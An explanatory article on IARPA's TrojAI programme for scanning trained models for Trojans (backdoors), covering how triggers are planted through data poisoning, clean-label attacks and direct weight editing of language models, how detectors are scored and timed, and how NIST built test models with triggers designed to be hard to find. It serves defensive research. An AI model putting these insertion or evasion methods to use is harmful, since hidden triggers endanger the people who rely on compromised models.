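# Scanning trained AI models for Trojans at 1,000 models a day

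## Trojans in trained models and the origin of the 1,000-a-day target

In machine learning, a Trojan, often called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into a trained model. It appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model otherwise works well, so its users have little reason to suspect it. In 2018 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began planning a programme called TrojAI. The agency wanted software that could inspect finished models for Trojans without human help, at a rate of about 1,000 models a day.

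The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited research teams to apply to the programme, illustrates a Trojan with traffic signs. Developers train an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, on photographs of the signs. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels on the photographs. An attacker adds a few photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign", and the network learns those examples too. It still classifies plain stop signs correctly, but once it is in a self-driving car, anyone who puts a yellow sticky note on a stop sign can make the car drive through it.

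The sticky note is the trigger. It has to be rare in normal use, or it will activate the Trojan during testing and reveal it. Ideally the attacker can place the trigger at will, but a naturally occurring feature also works if the attacker knows when it will be present. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives a military example, in which a classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. This selectivity distinguishes Trojans from cruder data poisoning, which makes a model worse in general.

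Ordinary accuracy tests miss Trojans because the test images usually don't contain the trigger. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 photographs of signs, none with a yellow square. A model with the sticky-note Trojan and a clean model (one nobody has put a Trojan in) might both get 9,800 right. A bigger test set from the same roads doesn't help much, because the tester would need pictures that contain the trigger and doesn't know what the trigger is.

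### How a Trojan gets in

Attackers most often insert Trojans by poisoning training data, and they need to poison very little of it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), cites an attack that worked after poisoning 1% of a recommender system's training data, and others that needed as little as 0.005%, or 50 examples in a million. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters the content of the examples so that the model learns the association even though every label is correct, which means that checking the labels won't reveal the attack.

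An attacker with access to the model file can edit the weights directly, without poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit that does this with only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Its developers tested it on two language models, with 1.5 billion and 6 billion weights. In many tests the Trojans worked nearly every time, and performance on ordinary tasks barely dropped. An attacker can also hide a Trojan in a network's architecture, meaning the way its parts connect. TrojAI excluded that method because a buyer can fairly easily compare the architecture with the published design.

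Trojans can also come from a model's supplier. Many organisations take a public model and adjust it slightly for their own use, a practice called transfer learning, and Trojans can survive the adjustment. The U.S. Army Research Office also pointed to vendors and model repositories that might be malicious, compromised or incompetent, and to tampering while a model is in storage or on its way to the user. Securing the training data is the obvious defence, but FedScoop's *Intelligence agency wants software to thwart AI trojan attacks* quoted the draft announcement as describing modern datasets as "impractical to clean or monitor", and a user who buys a finished model may never see the data. IARPA therefore chose to work on checking finished models before deployment, the last point at which a user can do so.

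On the public evidence, hidden triggers have so far been confined to the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that people have tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and have not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is only partly reassuring, because the detectors may have missed some Trojans. Mike Wolmetz of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the programme's test partners, described the problem as "very asymmetric" because Trojans are easy to insert and often impossible to detect.

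### Measuring Trojans and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the Trojan behaviour. If someone puts sticky notes on 200 stop signs and the classifier labels 184 of them as speed limit signs, the rate is 92%. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, TrojAI's programme manager, Kristopher Reese, estimated a rate of 90–95% for some of the programme's test models.

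A detector is software that takes a trained model and returns the probability that the model contains a Trojan. Detectors in TrojAI had white-box access, meaning they could read the model's weights, architecture and code as well as run it on inputs. The U.S. Army Research Office meant this to match the access a customer would have after buying or commissioning a model. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs.

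To act on the probabilities, an operator has to pick a threshold and flag every model that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of Trojaned models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged. Suppose a detector gives three Trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.65, the operator catches two of the three Trojans and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third Trojan but also flags one of the three clean models.

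ROC-AUC summarizes this trade-off over all possible thresholds. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Equivalently, ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen Trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The six models above make nine such pairs. The Trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.7 score above all three clean models, and the one at 0.4 scores above two of them. The Trojaned model therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

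ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector divided every score by ten, its ROC-AUC would still be 0.89, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. So a good ROC-AUC shows that a detector can rank models, but not where an operator should set the threshold or how many false alarms to expect.

### Trojans and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are closely related to Trojans and cause Trojan detectors a lot of trouble. An adversarial example is an input that makes a model err even though nobody tampered with the model. The attacker searches the trained model for a weakness it already has, whereas with a Trojan, someone planted the weakness beforehand.

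Trojans differ from adversarial examples in that someone planted them, but a scanner has no access to a model's history. The best-known adversarial examples add static too faint for a human eye, unlike a visible Trojan trigger such as a sticky note. Others are large, visible features that keep working from different viewing angles. The U.S. Army Research Office acknowledged that these can produce the same kind of error as a Trojan, "with the only difference being they are 'natural' instead of manufactured". So if a scanner finds a patch that makes a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, that doesn't yet show that anyone planted it. If the model is clean, the alarm is a false positive.

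The planners tried to keep the two apart in the design of the tests:

- Where possible, the evaluators would train the test models with the latest techniques for making adversarial examples rarer.
- Triggers would have a minimum size and would have to work under varied angles and lighting.
- In the first stage, a trigger would send images of every class to the same wrong class. Adversarial patches can do this too, but fewer of them do.

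They also hoped that the errors caused by planted triggers would be recognisably different from naturally occurring ones, since early research suggested that a Trojan was a more precise change to the model.

These measures helped only in part. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme and that the research teams had to build filters to remove them. The detectors had often flagged ordinary misclassification. If a model keeps confusing two kinds of sign, it is hard to tell whether it has a Trojan or is just badly trained. Ordinary training data also gives some clean models trigger-like weaknesses, which the programme called natural Trojans.

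### Where the figure of 1,000 a day came from

IARPA posted a draft announcement on 7 December 2018 and asked industry for comments by 4 January, according to the official notice in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. The 1,000-a-day figure comes from press coverage of that draft. Nextgov's *IARPA Is Trying Keep Adversaries From Corrupting AI Tools* (2018) reported that the software must be able to scan "roughly 1,000 AI systems per day with no human interaction". In January, FedTech's *Intelligence Community Searches for Ways to Protect AI from Tampering* (2019) gave the same figure. It quotes the draft at length but also relies on Nextgov, so it does not confirm the figure fully independently. Neither outlet gave a reason for the number. Route Fifty's *Detecting Trojans in AI*, which also covered the planned programme, described software that would autonomously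 inspect classifiers of small images but did not mention a daily rate.

The notice had warned that the draft could change. The final announcement, which the U.S. Army Research Office issued on 2 May 2019, requires a detector to get through the whole set of withheld models within 24 hours on a machine of a given specification, but does not explicitly set a daily quota. The first stage would have 100 test models, or about 15 minutes for each. In later stages the number would "likely increase to 1,000", which matches the earlier figure of 1,000 a day and allows about 1.5 minutes for each model (86.4 seconds if one machine takes them in turn).

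In the announcement, the U.S. Army Research Office listed the 1,000 among ways to make later stages harder, along with rarer Trojans, fewer example images and more classes. Since the total time was fixed, more models meant less time for each. The list gives no estimate of how many models an intelligence agency acquires in a day, or of how quickly it needs an answer about one. So 1,000 a day was a planning figure for test sets rather than a measured need. An agency that vets three models a week could accept a scan that takes an hour.

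The target may have been chosen for practical reasons, though this is a guess. The evaluators planned to test submissions as often as weekly, and a one-day run fits that schedule. Some of the later test sets were also to contain Trojans in only 2% of models. At that rate, a set of 100 would hold two Trojaned models, too few to measure detection reliably, while a set of 1,000 would hold twenty.

TrojAI never ran a test of 1,000 models. According to Reese and colleagues, its largest withheld test set had 504, all sentiment classifiers for text, in a round that opened in March 2021. Across all its rounds, the programme built 19,264 models, about half of them with Trojans. A scanner working at 1,000 models a day would need about 19 days to scan them all.

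### What the scanner had to do without

The speed requirement would be much less demanding if a scanner could use every clue that an investigator might want. The U.S. Army Research Office limited the task to "a standalone piece of AI software" and excluded five approaches:

- Inspecting the training data, or the log files from training. Poisoned examples tend to form an unusual cluster when a model processes its own training set, and methods that exploit this already existed in 2018. Without the data, a scanner has to infer the attack from its effect on the weights or on the model's behaviour.
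- Human judgement during the scan. An analyst who sees which part of a picture drives the model's answer might notice at once that it is a yellow square. The software has to turn that kind of observation into a probability by itself. Developers could still use human judgement while building a detector.
- Brute-force search, meaning that the scanner adds every possible trigger to a valid image and watches for a change of class. The planned triggers for the first stage were single-coloured polygons with up to twelve sides. Triangles alone, with their corners on a 20-by-20 grid over the sign, already run into the millions before one varies the colour. A scanner therefore needs some way to cut the search down, and the rules allowed that.
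- Checking that the model exactly matches a copy known to be good. With such a copy, a simple file comparison would expose any tampering. Without one, the scanner has to separate the traces of a Trojan from the ordinary differences between two honestly trained models, which can be large.
- Relying on knowledge of how the attacker inserted the Trojan. A detector that looks for the traces of mislabelled data could miss a Trojan that came from direct edits to the weights.

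The scanner also had to judge each model without using information from the others in the test, so it couldn't look for outliers in a batch. But it had full white-box access and, in most of the planned stages, a few clean example inputs.

In practice, the ban on a known good copy was less strict for large language models. In early rounds, the evaluators trained models from scratch, each from a different random starting point, so even clean models had very different weights. This was too expensive for large language models, so the evaluators fine-tuned public ones, that is, they trained an existing model a little further. A detector could then check how far a model's weights had moved from the public original. Reese and colleagues say this made detection "significantly easier", which is a reason to be cautious when comparing results between rounds.

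These rules apply only to the tests. An agency checking a real purchase should ask for the training data and compare the file with the supplier's original if it can. The exclusions describe the worst case, in which a model arrives with no trustworthy history, which is when a scanner is most useful.

### The programme from 2020 to 2026

TrojAI started in 2020 and was planned to last two years. IARPA lists Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as lead contractors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the public leaderboard. The first tests used image classifiers. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more domains, which came to include reinforcement learning agents, malware detectors and large language models. The extension also added a second goal, removing Trojans from models, because discarding an expensive model after an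 alarm is often impractical. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

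## The steps of an automated inspection and the time each may take

An automated inspection starts when a model file arrives and ends when the computer has recorded a probability and is ready for the next file. Software loads the model, identifies its network type and inputs, and runs the detector. At 1,000 models a day nobody watches these steps, so a mistake that an engineer would spot in a minute can spoil a night's results.

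The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a pipeline of this kind for TrojAI and published how it worked. To compare detectors, NIST ran each one that research teams submitted on a fixed collection of withheld models. An agency would instead run one detector on a stream of new models, but the steps for each model are nearly the same.

### From the model file to a probability

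A file can go missing before the inspection starts. NIST's server checked a shared Google Drive account for new submissions every few minutes and matched them to tests by file name. Majurski (2022), in *Leaderboard Updates*, told teams that a misnamed file would match no test and produce only a warning. This is a nuisance for a research team, but in an agency, a model that never enters the queue might go into service unscanned, so the operator should check that every file received has a result.

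The file can also change while it waits. Under the rules in NIST's *Submission*, a team could replace its file while the job was in the queue, and the server would run the newer version and log which file it had used. If a purchased model were swapped this way, the scanner could clear one file and the agency could deploy another. The usual remedy is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, on arrival and again before deployment, and compare the two.

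Loading the model is a security risk because some file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. NIST faced little of this risk because the programme's own evaluators had produced the test models. An agency would distrust the models, but the isolation NIST used for detectors it distrusted helps here too. Loading can also fail because of a damaged download, a missing software library, or a model too big for the GPU (the graphics processor that does most of the computing for a neural network). These failures usually stop the program with an error, so they are easy to detect.

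Loading a model also takes time. The 24 models in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 total 305 gigabytes, an average of 12.7 gigabytes each. A solid-state drive that reads 500 megabytes a second takes about 25 seconds to load one, which is more than a quarter of an 86.4-second budget. The small sentiment classifiers of March 2021 average 13 megabytes and load almost instantly.

Next, the scanner has to recognise the architecture and the input format. NIST made this easy in its first four rounds by giving each detector the model and a folder of example pictures with the class number in the file name. For the early text rounds, it added the matching tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads) and a setting that identified which part of the model's internal output summarised the text. A buyer may have to work all this out from the model file and its documentation.

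A wrong guess about the input format can be worse than a crash. Suppose the developers trained a network on pixel values between 0 and 1, and the scanner feeds it values between 0 and 255. The network still assigns a class to every picture and the detector still returns a probability, but the probability is meaningless. If the scanner has some clean examples, it can check for this error with little computation by running them first. If a traffic-sign classifier that should be right 98% of the time classifies only 20% of the examples correctly, the scanner should stop and report an error.

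Some detectors also depend on the model's architecture. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) compares several detectors on TrojAI's models. One of them, ULP, learns from reference models already known to be clean or Trojaned. The researchers ran it only on the first round because it could not handle the variety of model structures in later rounds. The detector in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) has settings tuned for each architecture, so a scanner that misidentified a model's architecture would apply the wrong settings without any visible error.

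A running detector may crash, run out of memory or never finish. NIST's server started the detector afresh for each model, with read-only test data, an empty scratch folder and no network connection, but a single time limit covered the whole collection. When time ran out, the server killed the detector before it could save its work, so a detector that hung on the thirtieth model could leave all the later ones unscanned. An unattended scanner also needs a time limit for each model. Some detectors can return a provisional answer when they reach that limit. K-Arm, for example, looks for a small trigger that changes the model's answers, and when its time is up it can stop and judge the model by the smallest trigger found so far.

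The detector's output was a single number in a text file. If the file was missing or unreadable, NIST substituted a probability of 0.5. TrojAI's main score was cross-entropy, which is the average penalty across all models. If the detector gives a model probability *p* of being Trojaned, the penalty is −ln *p* for a Trojaned model and −ln(1 − *p*) for a clean one. A perfect score is 0, and a probability of 0.5 always adds a penalty of 0.693. If a detector scans 240 of 288 models with an average penalty of 0.30 and runs out of time for the other 48, the unfinished models raise its score from 0.30 to (240 × 0.30 + 48 × 0.693) ÷ 288, or about 0.37, which is above the programme's target of 0.347.

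Substituting 0.5 would be dangerous in real use, because if the operator flags only models that score above 0.65, a model the detector never examined would pass as clean. The operator should record "not scanned" as a separate result and hold the model back until a scan succeeds.

Then the system logs the result. For each submission, NIST's *Results* lists the running time, any failure to start the detector and any failure to read its output. NIST hid the detector's messages during official tests because a team could have used them to leak information about the withheld models. As a result, a team could learn that its detector had failed but not why. From round 9, detectors could also save the measurements behind each probability. An agency would want those measurements so that it could explain why the scanner rejected an expensive model.

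Finally, the machine must be cleaned up before the next model is scanned. NIST deleted the scratch folder after each model. If temporary files fill the disk, or a dead program still holds GPU memory, every later scan may fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Leftover files could also affect the next result.

### The machines NIST used

NIST's first test server had six Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each. NIST divided the server into six virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but run on one physical machine. Each had its own GPU, 10 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory. Four ran the official evaluations. The other two served as a trial server, where teams could test their software on a few public models before an official run.

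Each detector arrived in a container, a single file that holds a program and the libraries it needs. Containers save the evaluators from installing every team's software, but they share the core of the operating system with their host, so they separate programs only partly. The virtual machine adds a second barrier. NIST also cut the internet connection while a detector ran, and the server fetched submissions itself and never accepted incoming connections.

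Each submission ran on one machine with one GPU, so NIST could use the four evaluation machines to test four submissions at once, but not to speed up any single test.

This was close to what the U.S. Army Research Office had promised in 2019, which was one V100 with 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, 10 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The main difference was the doubled GPU memory, which became important later. TrojAI's largest language models had up to 9 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common way to store them, the weights of a model that size take up 18 gigabytes, more than the GPU promised in 2019 could hold.

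NIST later moved to A100 GPUs, a newer generation. NIST's *System Architecture* lists 40 gigabytes of GPU memory, 15 processor cores and 112 gibibytes of ordinary memory for each submission, and says that three evaluations and one trial can run at the same time. The trial server stopped a job after 30 minutes. Because an A100 is faster than a V100, it does more computation in a minute of scanning in a late round than a V100 did in 2020, so running times from different rounds are only roughly comparable.

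### What 86.4 seconds means

The 86.4 seconds available per model must cover everything from starting the detector to clearing the scratch folder. That figure holds only if the machine is never idle and never has to repeat a failed scan. An operator who keeps a tenth of the day in reserve has about 78 seconds per model.

With more machines, each scan can take longer. Since a day has 86,400 seconds:

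GPUs needed = models per day × seconds per model ÷ 86,400

At 5 seconds per model, one GPU can scan 1,000 models in under an hour and a half. At 10 minutes per model, the formula gives 6.9, so seven GPUs are enough, though they would be busy 99% of the time. One detector that searches for triggers needs 50 hours per model, which would require about 2,083 GPUs. An agency could easily buy seven GPUs, but 2,083 would fill a sizeable data centre, just to check models before they are used.

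The formula measures throughput, the number of models finished per day, but not how long a model's owner has to wait. With 2,083 GPUs, the 50-hour detector would eventually complete 1,000 models a day, but each scan would still take 50 hours. Extra GPUs shorten the wait only if the scan can be divided. For example, a detector that checks each possible target class separately could split the classes among several GPUs. Extra GPUs help much less if the detector must finish one step before it chooses the next.

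It also matters whether 86.4 seconds is an average or a cap on every scan. Suppose a detector clears 950 models in 40 seconds each and spends 15 minutes on each of the 50 that look suspicious. The total is 83,000 seconds, just under a day. A strict cap of 86.4 seconds would cut off all 50 long scans, where extra time is most likely to help. The 2019 announcement set a limit for the whole collection, so some scans could take longer than others. But the detector inspected one model at a time, and NIST's interface did not pass it the time remaining, so the developers had to decide in advance how much time each model could use.

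### The ban on learning from the other models

A detector had to judge each test model independently of the others, and NIST enforced this rule by calling the detector separately for each model. The U.S. Army Research Office let detectors process several models in parallel to save time.

The most obvious delay is repeated startup. If a detector takes 10 seconds to start and load its own files, restarting it for each of 1,000 models takes 10,000 seconds, or almost 12% of the day. A program that stayed in memory would spend those 10 seconds only once.

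The ban can also force a detector to repeat a search. If a compromised supplier put the same trigger into 50 models, a detector with a memory could spend an hour finding the trigger in the first model and then try it on the other 49 in seconds. Without a memory, it would have to search 50 times. TrojAI's planners intended each Trojaned model to have a different trigger, so a memory would have saved less time in TrojAI than it might against a real attacker who reuses triggers.

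Examining models one at a time also makes calibration worse. If a new version of some popular training software raised every clean model's score by 0.2, somebody looking at the whole day's results would notice the shift, but a detector that examines each model separately couldn't, and it might raise hundreds of false alarms.

There were still good reasons for the ban. It made each model's result independent of the other models in the queue and of their order. A customer with one model would get as good a scan as a customer with 1,000, and an operator could split the work among many machines that never communicate. An agency could relax the ban, but then a supplier that submits many models could influence what the scanner treats as normal. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the ban for the official score and let the operator compare scores across models afterwards.

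### The cost of preparing a detector

The time limit covered scanning only. The U.S. Army Research Office let teams use as much time and hardware as they liked to develop and train a detector beforehand, but the evaluators would reject any supplementary dataset that amounted to scanning in advance, such as the results of a brute-force search for triggers.

This favours detectors that do most of their computation before the first scan. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes an extreme case called MNTD, which trains thousands of small "shadow models", some clean and some with Trojans, and then trains a second network to tell the two groups apart. On a task with small images of handwritten digits, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train and the second network took 125 seconds. With 4,096 shadow models, preparation takes 49,277 seconds, or about 14 hours.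 After that, each scan takes a few milliseconds.

The preparation time per model depends on how many similar models arrive. Preparation adds 49 seconds per model when spread over 1,000 scans, and 5 seconds over 10,000. Ignoring differences in hardware, MNTD would take less total time than a detector that needs no training but takes 290 seconds per scan after about 170 models. All of those models would have to do the same kind of task, and the agency would have to repeat the preparation for a different kind, such as speech recognition.

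The 12-second figure also applies only to very small networks. If each shadow model took an hour, 4,096 of them would take one GPU 171 days. The MNTD paper reports good results with as few as 256 shadow models, which would cut the time to 11 days, although accuracy kept improving as more were added.

The TrojAI programme supplied part of what the teams needed for training by giving them about 1,000 labelled reference models in each of the first four rounds. From round 9, NIST also required every detector to have a "configure mode", in which it relearns its settings from a new set of labelled models instead of scanning. This was meant to let other users adapt a detector to their own models without its developers' help. They would still have to obtain the labelled models, which for large networks are likely to cost far more than the scanning.

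Long preparation doesn't guarantee an accurate scan either. ULP was trained on 500 reference models and then took only 0.1 seconds to scan each model on the test server in round 1, but its ROC-AUC was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

### The limits NIST set

Time limits are known for five of TrojAI's rounds. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* gives them for the first four, along with running times from NIST's server. For round 10, Reese and colleagues give 10 minutes per model, or 24 hours for its 144 test models. In the table, the time per model is the limit for the whole set divided by the number of models. The last column shows the average time taken by the detector with the best cross-entropy among the results in the K-Arm comparison.

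| Round | Task | Test models | Limit for the whole set | Time available per model | Time the leading detector took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 100 | 24 hours | 864 seconds | 290 seconds |
| 2 | Image classification | 144 | 24 hours | 600 seconds | 490 seconds |
| 3 | Image classification | 288 | 36 hours, later probably 48 | 450 seconds, later probably 600 | 232 seconds |
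| 4 | Image classification | 288 | 48 hours | 600 seconds | 211 seconds |
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 24 hours | 600 seconds | – |

The sources give different time limits for round 3. Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, announced an increase from 24 to 36 hours because the number of models had grown, while the K-Arm paper gives 48 hours. NIST probably raised the limit again after the announcement. One detector in the K-Arm comparison averaged 599 seconds per model on that round's 288 models, a total of just under 48 hours, which would have exceeded a 36-hour limit.

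NIST also gives a general limit of 36 hours for evaluations on its A100 machines, without tying it to a round. For TrojAI's largest test set, which has 504 models, that would allow 257 seconds per model. Even the original 24-hour limit would have allowed 171. Enforcing an average of 86.4 seconds on that set would have required a limit of about 12 hours, and no known limit for an official evaluation is below 24. It is therefore very unlikely that NIST ever enforced the 86-second budget. The 2019 plan was to add models and keep the time fixed, but the programme increased both as it went on.

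The leading detectors in the table finished well inside their limits in most rounds, but they still took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as 86.4 seconds. An accurate scan may not need that long. The leaderboard ranked detectors by cross-entropy, so teams that had several minutes available gained nothing in the ranking by running faster.

They do suggest that throughput was a manageable problem for small image classifiers. K-Arm took 201 seconds per model in round 4, with a ROC-AUC of 0.90. Three V100s running it could have scanned 1,000 such models a day by early 2021, according to the GPU formula. The slowest of the leading detectors took 490 seconds per model and would have needed six. Three or six V100s would be a modest expense for an intelligence agency, though using more than one breaks the one-machine condition behind the 86.4-second figure.

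Other methods couldn't meet even the generous limits. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that searches for a trigger for every class, ran out of time in all four image rounds. It did so in round 1 even though it had averaged 624 seconds per model on the K-Arm researchers' own machine, well below the 864 allowed. The researchers don't explain the difference, but it shows why a team should not rely on timings from its own laboratory. In the later rounds Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model, so scanning 1,000 models a day would have required at least 348 GPUs.

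A faster detector, described in *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks*, averaged less than 60 seconds per model on an ordinary processor, without a GPU. It classified about 70% of the round 1 models correctly and 82% of those in round 2. One machine could therefore have scanned 1,000 models a day in 2021, but at those accuracy rates it would have misclassified about 180 to 300 of them.

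Competitions outside TrojAI have treated time very differently. The European Space Agency's contest to recover triggers from forecasting models set no limit and did not measure running times. Its organisers suggest a strict limit per model as one option for future contests in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). The Rayan AI Contest, hosted by Sharif University of Technology in Iran, allowed a detector one minute per model on a single RTX 4090, a GPU sold mainly for gaming, according to *No Trust Issues Here* by Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2025). That is tighter than TrojAI's 86.4 seconds, although the GPU is several years newer than a V100. The best team classified 79% of the models correctly, and Nafisi and colleagues came second with 78%, using a method tuned to one fairly small image-classifier architecture. At 1,000 models a day, 79% accuracy would mean about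 210 wrong verdicts daily.

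## How the collections of test models are built

Researchers need labelled models to test a Trojan detector, just as they need labelled images to test an image classifier. Each model is a single test case because the detector gives only one answer per model, though it may try 10,000 pictures on that model during the scan. The evaluators have to train the test models themselves because nobody knows for certain which models in public repositories contain Trojans.

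Each data point is a trained model, so building a collection takes a lot of computing time. Reese and colleagues estimate that even a fairly simple model, such as one of TrojAI's image classifiers, takes 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 GPU. The image round of December 2020 has 1,584 models, so one GPU would need about 11 to 22 months to train them all.

The effort of building models also limits the variety a test can cover. For the image round of February 2021, the evaluators recorded 60 settings for each model, including the number of classes, the length of training and the chance of rain in the pictures. They calculated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, and their analysis of that round used about 300.

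### Making one round of image classifiers

The early image rounds used synthetic pictures. The evaluators' software pasted a traffic sign onto a street photograph, such as one from Cityscapes, a public collection of city scenes. It then added fog or rain to some of the pictures. Software can produce any number of pictures this way, and the sign's exact position in each is known, so it is easy to put a trigger on the sign.

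For the first stage, the U.S. Army Research Office specified that the trigger be a polygon of a single colour covering between 2% and 25% of the sign. On a sign of 100 by 100 pixels, the smallest trigger would have about the area of a 14-by-14-pixel square, and the largest would have the area of a 50-by-50-pixel square.

The evaluators then decided what the trigger should do. In the simplest design, which TrojAI called one-to-one, the trigger makes the model classify images from one source class as one target class. For example, a red polygon on a class 2 sign might make the model classify it as class 3. In a one-to-two design, a blue polygon could also make the model classify a class 2 sign as class 4. The evaluators put at most four triggers in a model because more could increase ordinary misclassification, and they had to make the triggers in one model different enough for the network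 to distinguish them.

The evaluators poisoned the data with two kinds of altered pictures. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures of class 2. The evaluators might put the red polygon on 100 of them and change those labels to class 3. If these were the only altered pictures, the network could learn a simpler rule, that a red polygon means class 3 whatever the sign. So the evaluators also put the polygon on some signs of other classes and left those labels correct, which forces the network to learn the combination of sign and polygon.

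In the early rounds, they then trained each network from scratch. For a clean model, they left out the relabelled pictures.

Before release, a finished model had to be accurate on ordinary pictures, and if it was supposed to have a Trojan, the attack success rate had to be high enough. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) describes a separate collection of models that failed one of these checks or were surplus, and warns that they may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

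These checks make the labels meaningful, because it is hard to say that a model has a Trojan if the trigger works on only 5% of pictures. But they also bias the collection towards Trojans that work reliably. An attacker who only needs to make one car run one stop sign might accept a success rate too low for a test model. A good score on the released models doesn't show that a detector would find such a Trojan.

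Finally, the evaluators divided the models into three sets. In February 2021, they published 1,007 as reference models, with labels, so that research teams could build detectors. They withheld 288 as the test set, which NIST used for the leaderboard, and another 288 as the holdout set. Teams could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, so a team could fit its detector to the test models without seeing them, by repeatedly changing a setting and checking whether its score improved. The evaluators could use the holdout set to check for this.

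### The size of the collections

TrojAI's 19,264 models take up 3,258.6 gigabytes. The table groups the model counts that Reese and colleagues give for each round and includes 334 models that the evaluators built for rounds on removing Trojans.

| Type of model | Models | Largest test set | Total size | Average size per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (sentiment, names, question answering) | 6,882 | 504 | 1,088 GB | 158 MB |
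| Image classification | 6,790 | 288 | 1,042 GB | 154 MB |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 462 | 44 GB | 17 MB |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 296 | 61 GB | 32 MB |
| Object detection | 918 | 185 | 208 GB | 226 MB |
| Large language models | 194 | 136 | 815 GB | 4,203 MB |

Large language models are 1% of the collection by number and 25% by size.

The largest test set, from March 2021, had 504 sentiment classifiers, about half the planned number. That round also had a holdout set of 504 models, which brought the total withheld to 1,008, but NIST scored the two sets separately.

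The evaluators had enough models for a bigger test, at least for small text classifiers. There are 28,235 leftover models, more than in the official collection, and 15,464 of them come from that same round. Even if most of those 15,464 were unusable, the rest could probably fill a test set of 1,000. The limit may have been server time, since NIST had four evaluation machines and several teams wanted to submit often.

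For large language models, training cost was a much tighter limit. The April 2024 round had 12 reference models and 12 test models. The October 2024 round had 11 reference models and 136 test models. This increase in test models may be partly because the files were much smaller, averaging 2.2 gigabytes in October compared with 12.7 in April.

A test on 12 models gives little information about how good a detector is. If a detector is right 80% of the time in the long run, chance alone can move its measured accuracy by 23 percentage points in either direction on a set of 12. The margin is about 7 points on 136 models and 3.5 on 504. ROC-AUC is also unreliable on small sets. If 6 of the 12 models have Trojans, one Trojaned model that drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the ROC-AUC by 0.17. The April 2024 leaderboard could show that a method had promise, but it couldn't reliably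 rank two good ones.

### Triggers that are harder to find

The planners had meant to begin with global triggers, which send every class to the same target. A class-conditional trigger works only on signs from its source class, which gives a detector that checks the possibilities one by one many more to check. With *N* classes, a global trigger has *N* possible targets, but a class-conditional trigger has *N* × (*N* − 1) possible pairs of source and target. For 5 classes, that is 5 targets compared with 20 pairs. Some extra models the evaluators made to accompany the February 2021 round had 95 classes, which gives 8,930 pairs. A detector with 86.4 seconds per model could spend less than a hundredth of a second on each pair.

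The evaluators could also make a trigger depend on position or colour. A spatial trigger works only in a particular place, such as the bottom left of the sign. A spectral trigger works only in a particular colour, so a blue polygon has no effect if the trigger is a red polygon of the same shape. A detector can therefore find the right shape but fail to set off the Trojan because the position or colour is wrong.

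Some TrojAI triggers were Instagram-style filters that tinted the whole picture, for example in sepia. Many detectors look for a small patch that changes the model's answer, and these triggers have no such patch. The evaluators also gave some polygon triggers a texture, which makes them harder to reconstruct than a patch of uniform colour.

The later rounds took the same ideas to other kinds of model:

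- Object detectors mark each object in a picture with a box. Besides changing a label, a trigger could move a box, add a false one or delete a real one. In one example, the model finds every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger on it.
- In text rounds, the trigger was a word or short phrase somewhere in the input. Odd combinations of words rarely occur by accident, but a reader may notice them. Common idioms attract less attention, but an innocent user may type one and set off the Trojan.
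- In the reinforcement learning rounds, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava. In one version, the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, and an agent that saw it would head for the lava. Such a cross can occur naturally, so an attacker wouldn't need to tamper with the agent's sensors.
- For a malware detector that reads 135 measurements of a PDF file, the evaluators changed between 3 and 30 of the most influential measurements in harmless files and left the labels correct. The model learned to associate those values with harmless files.

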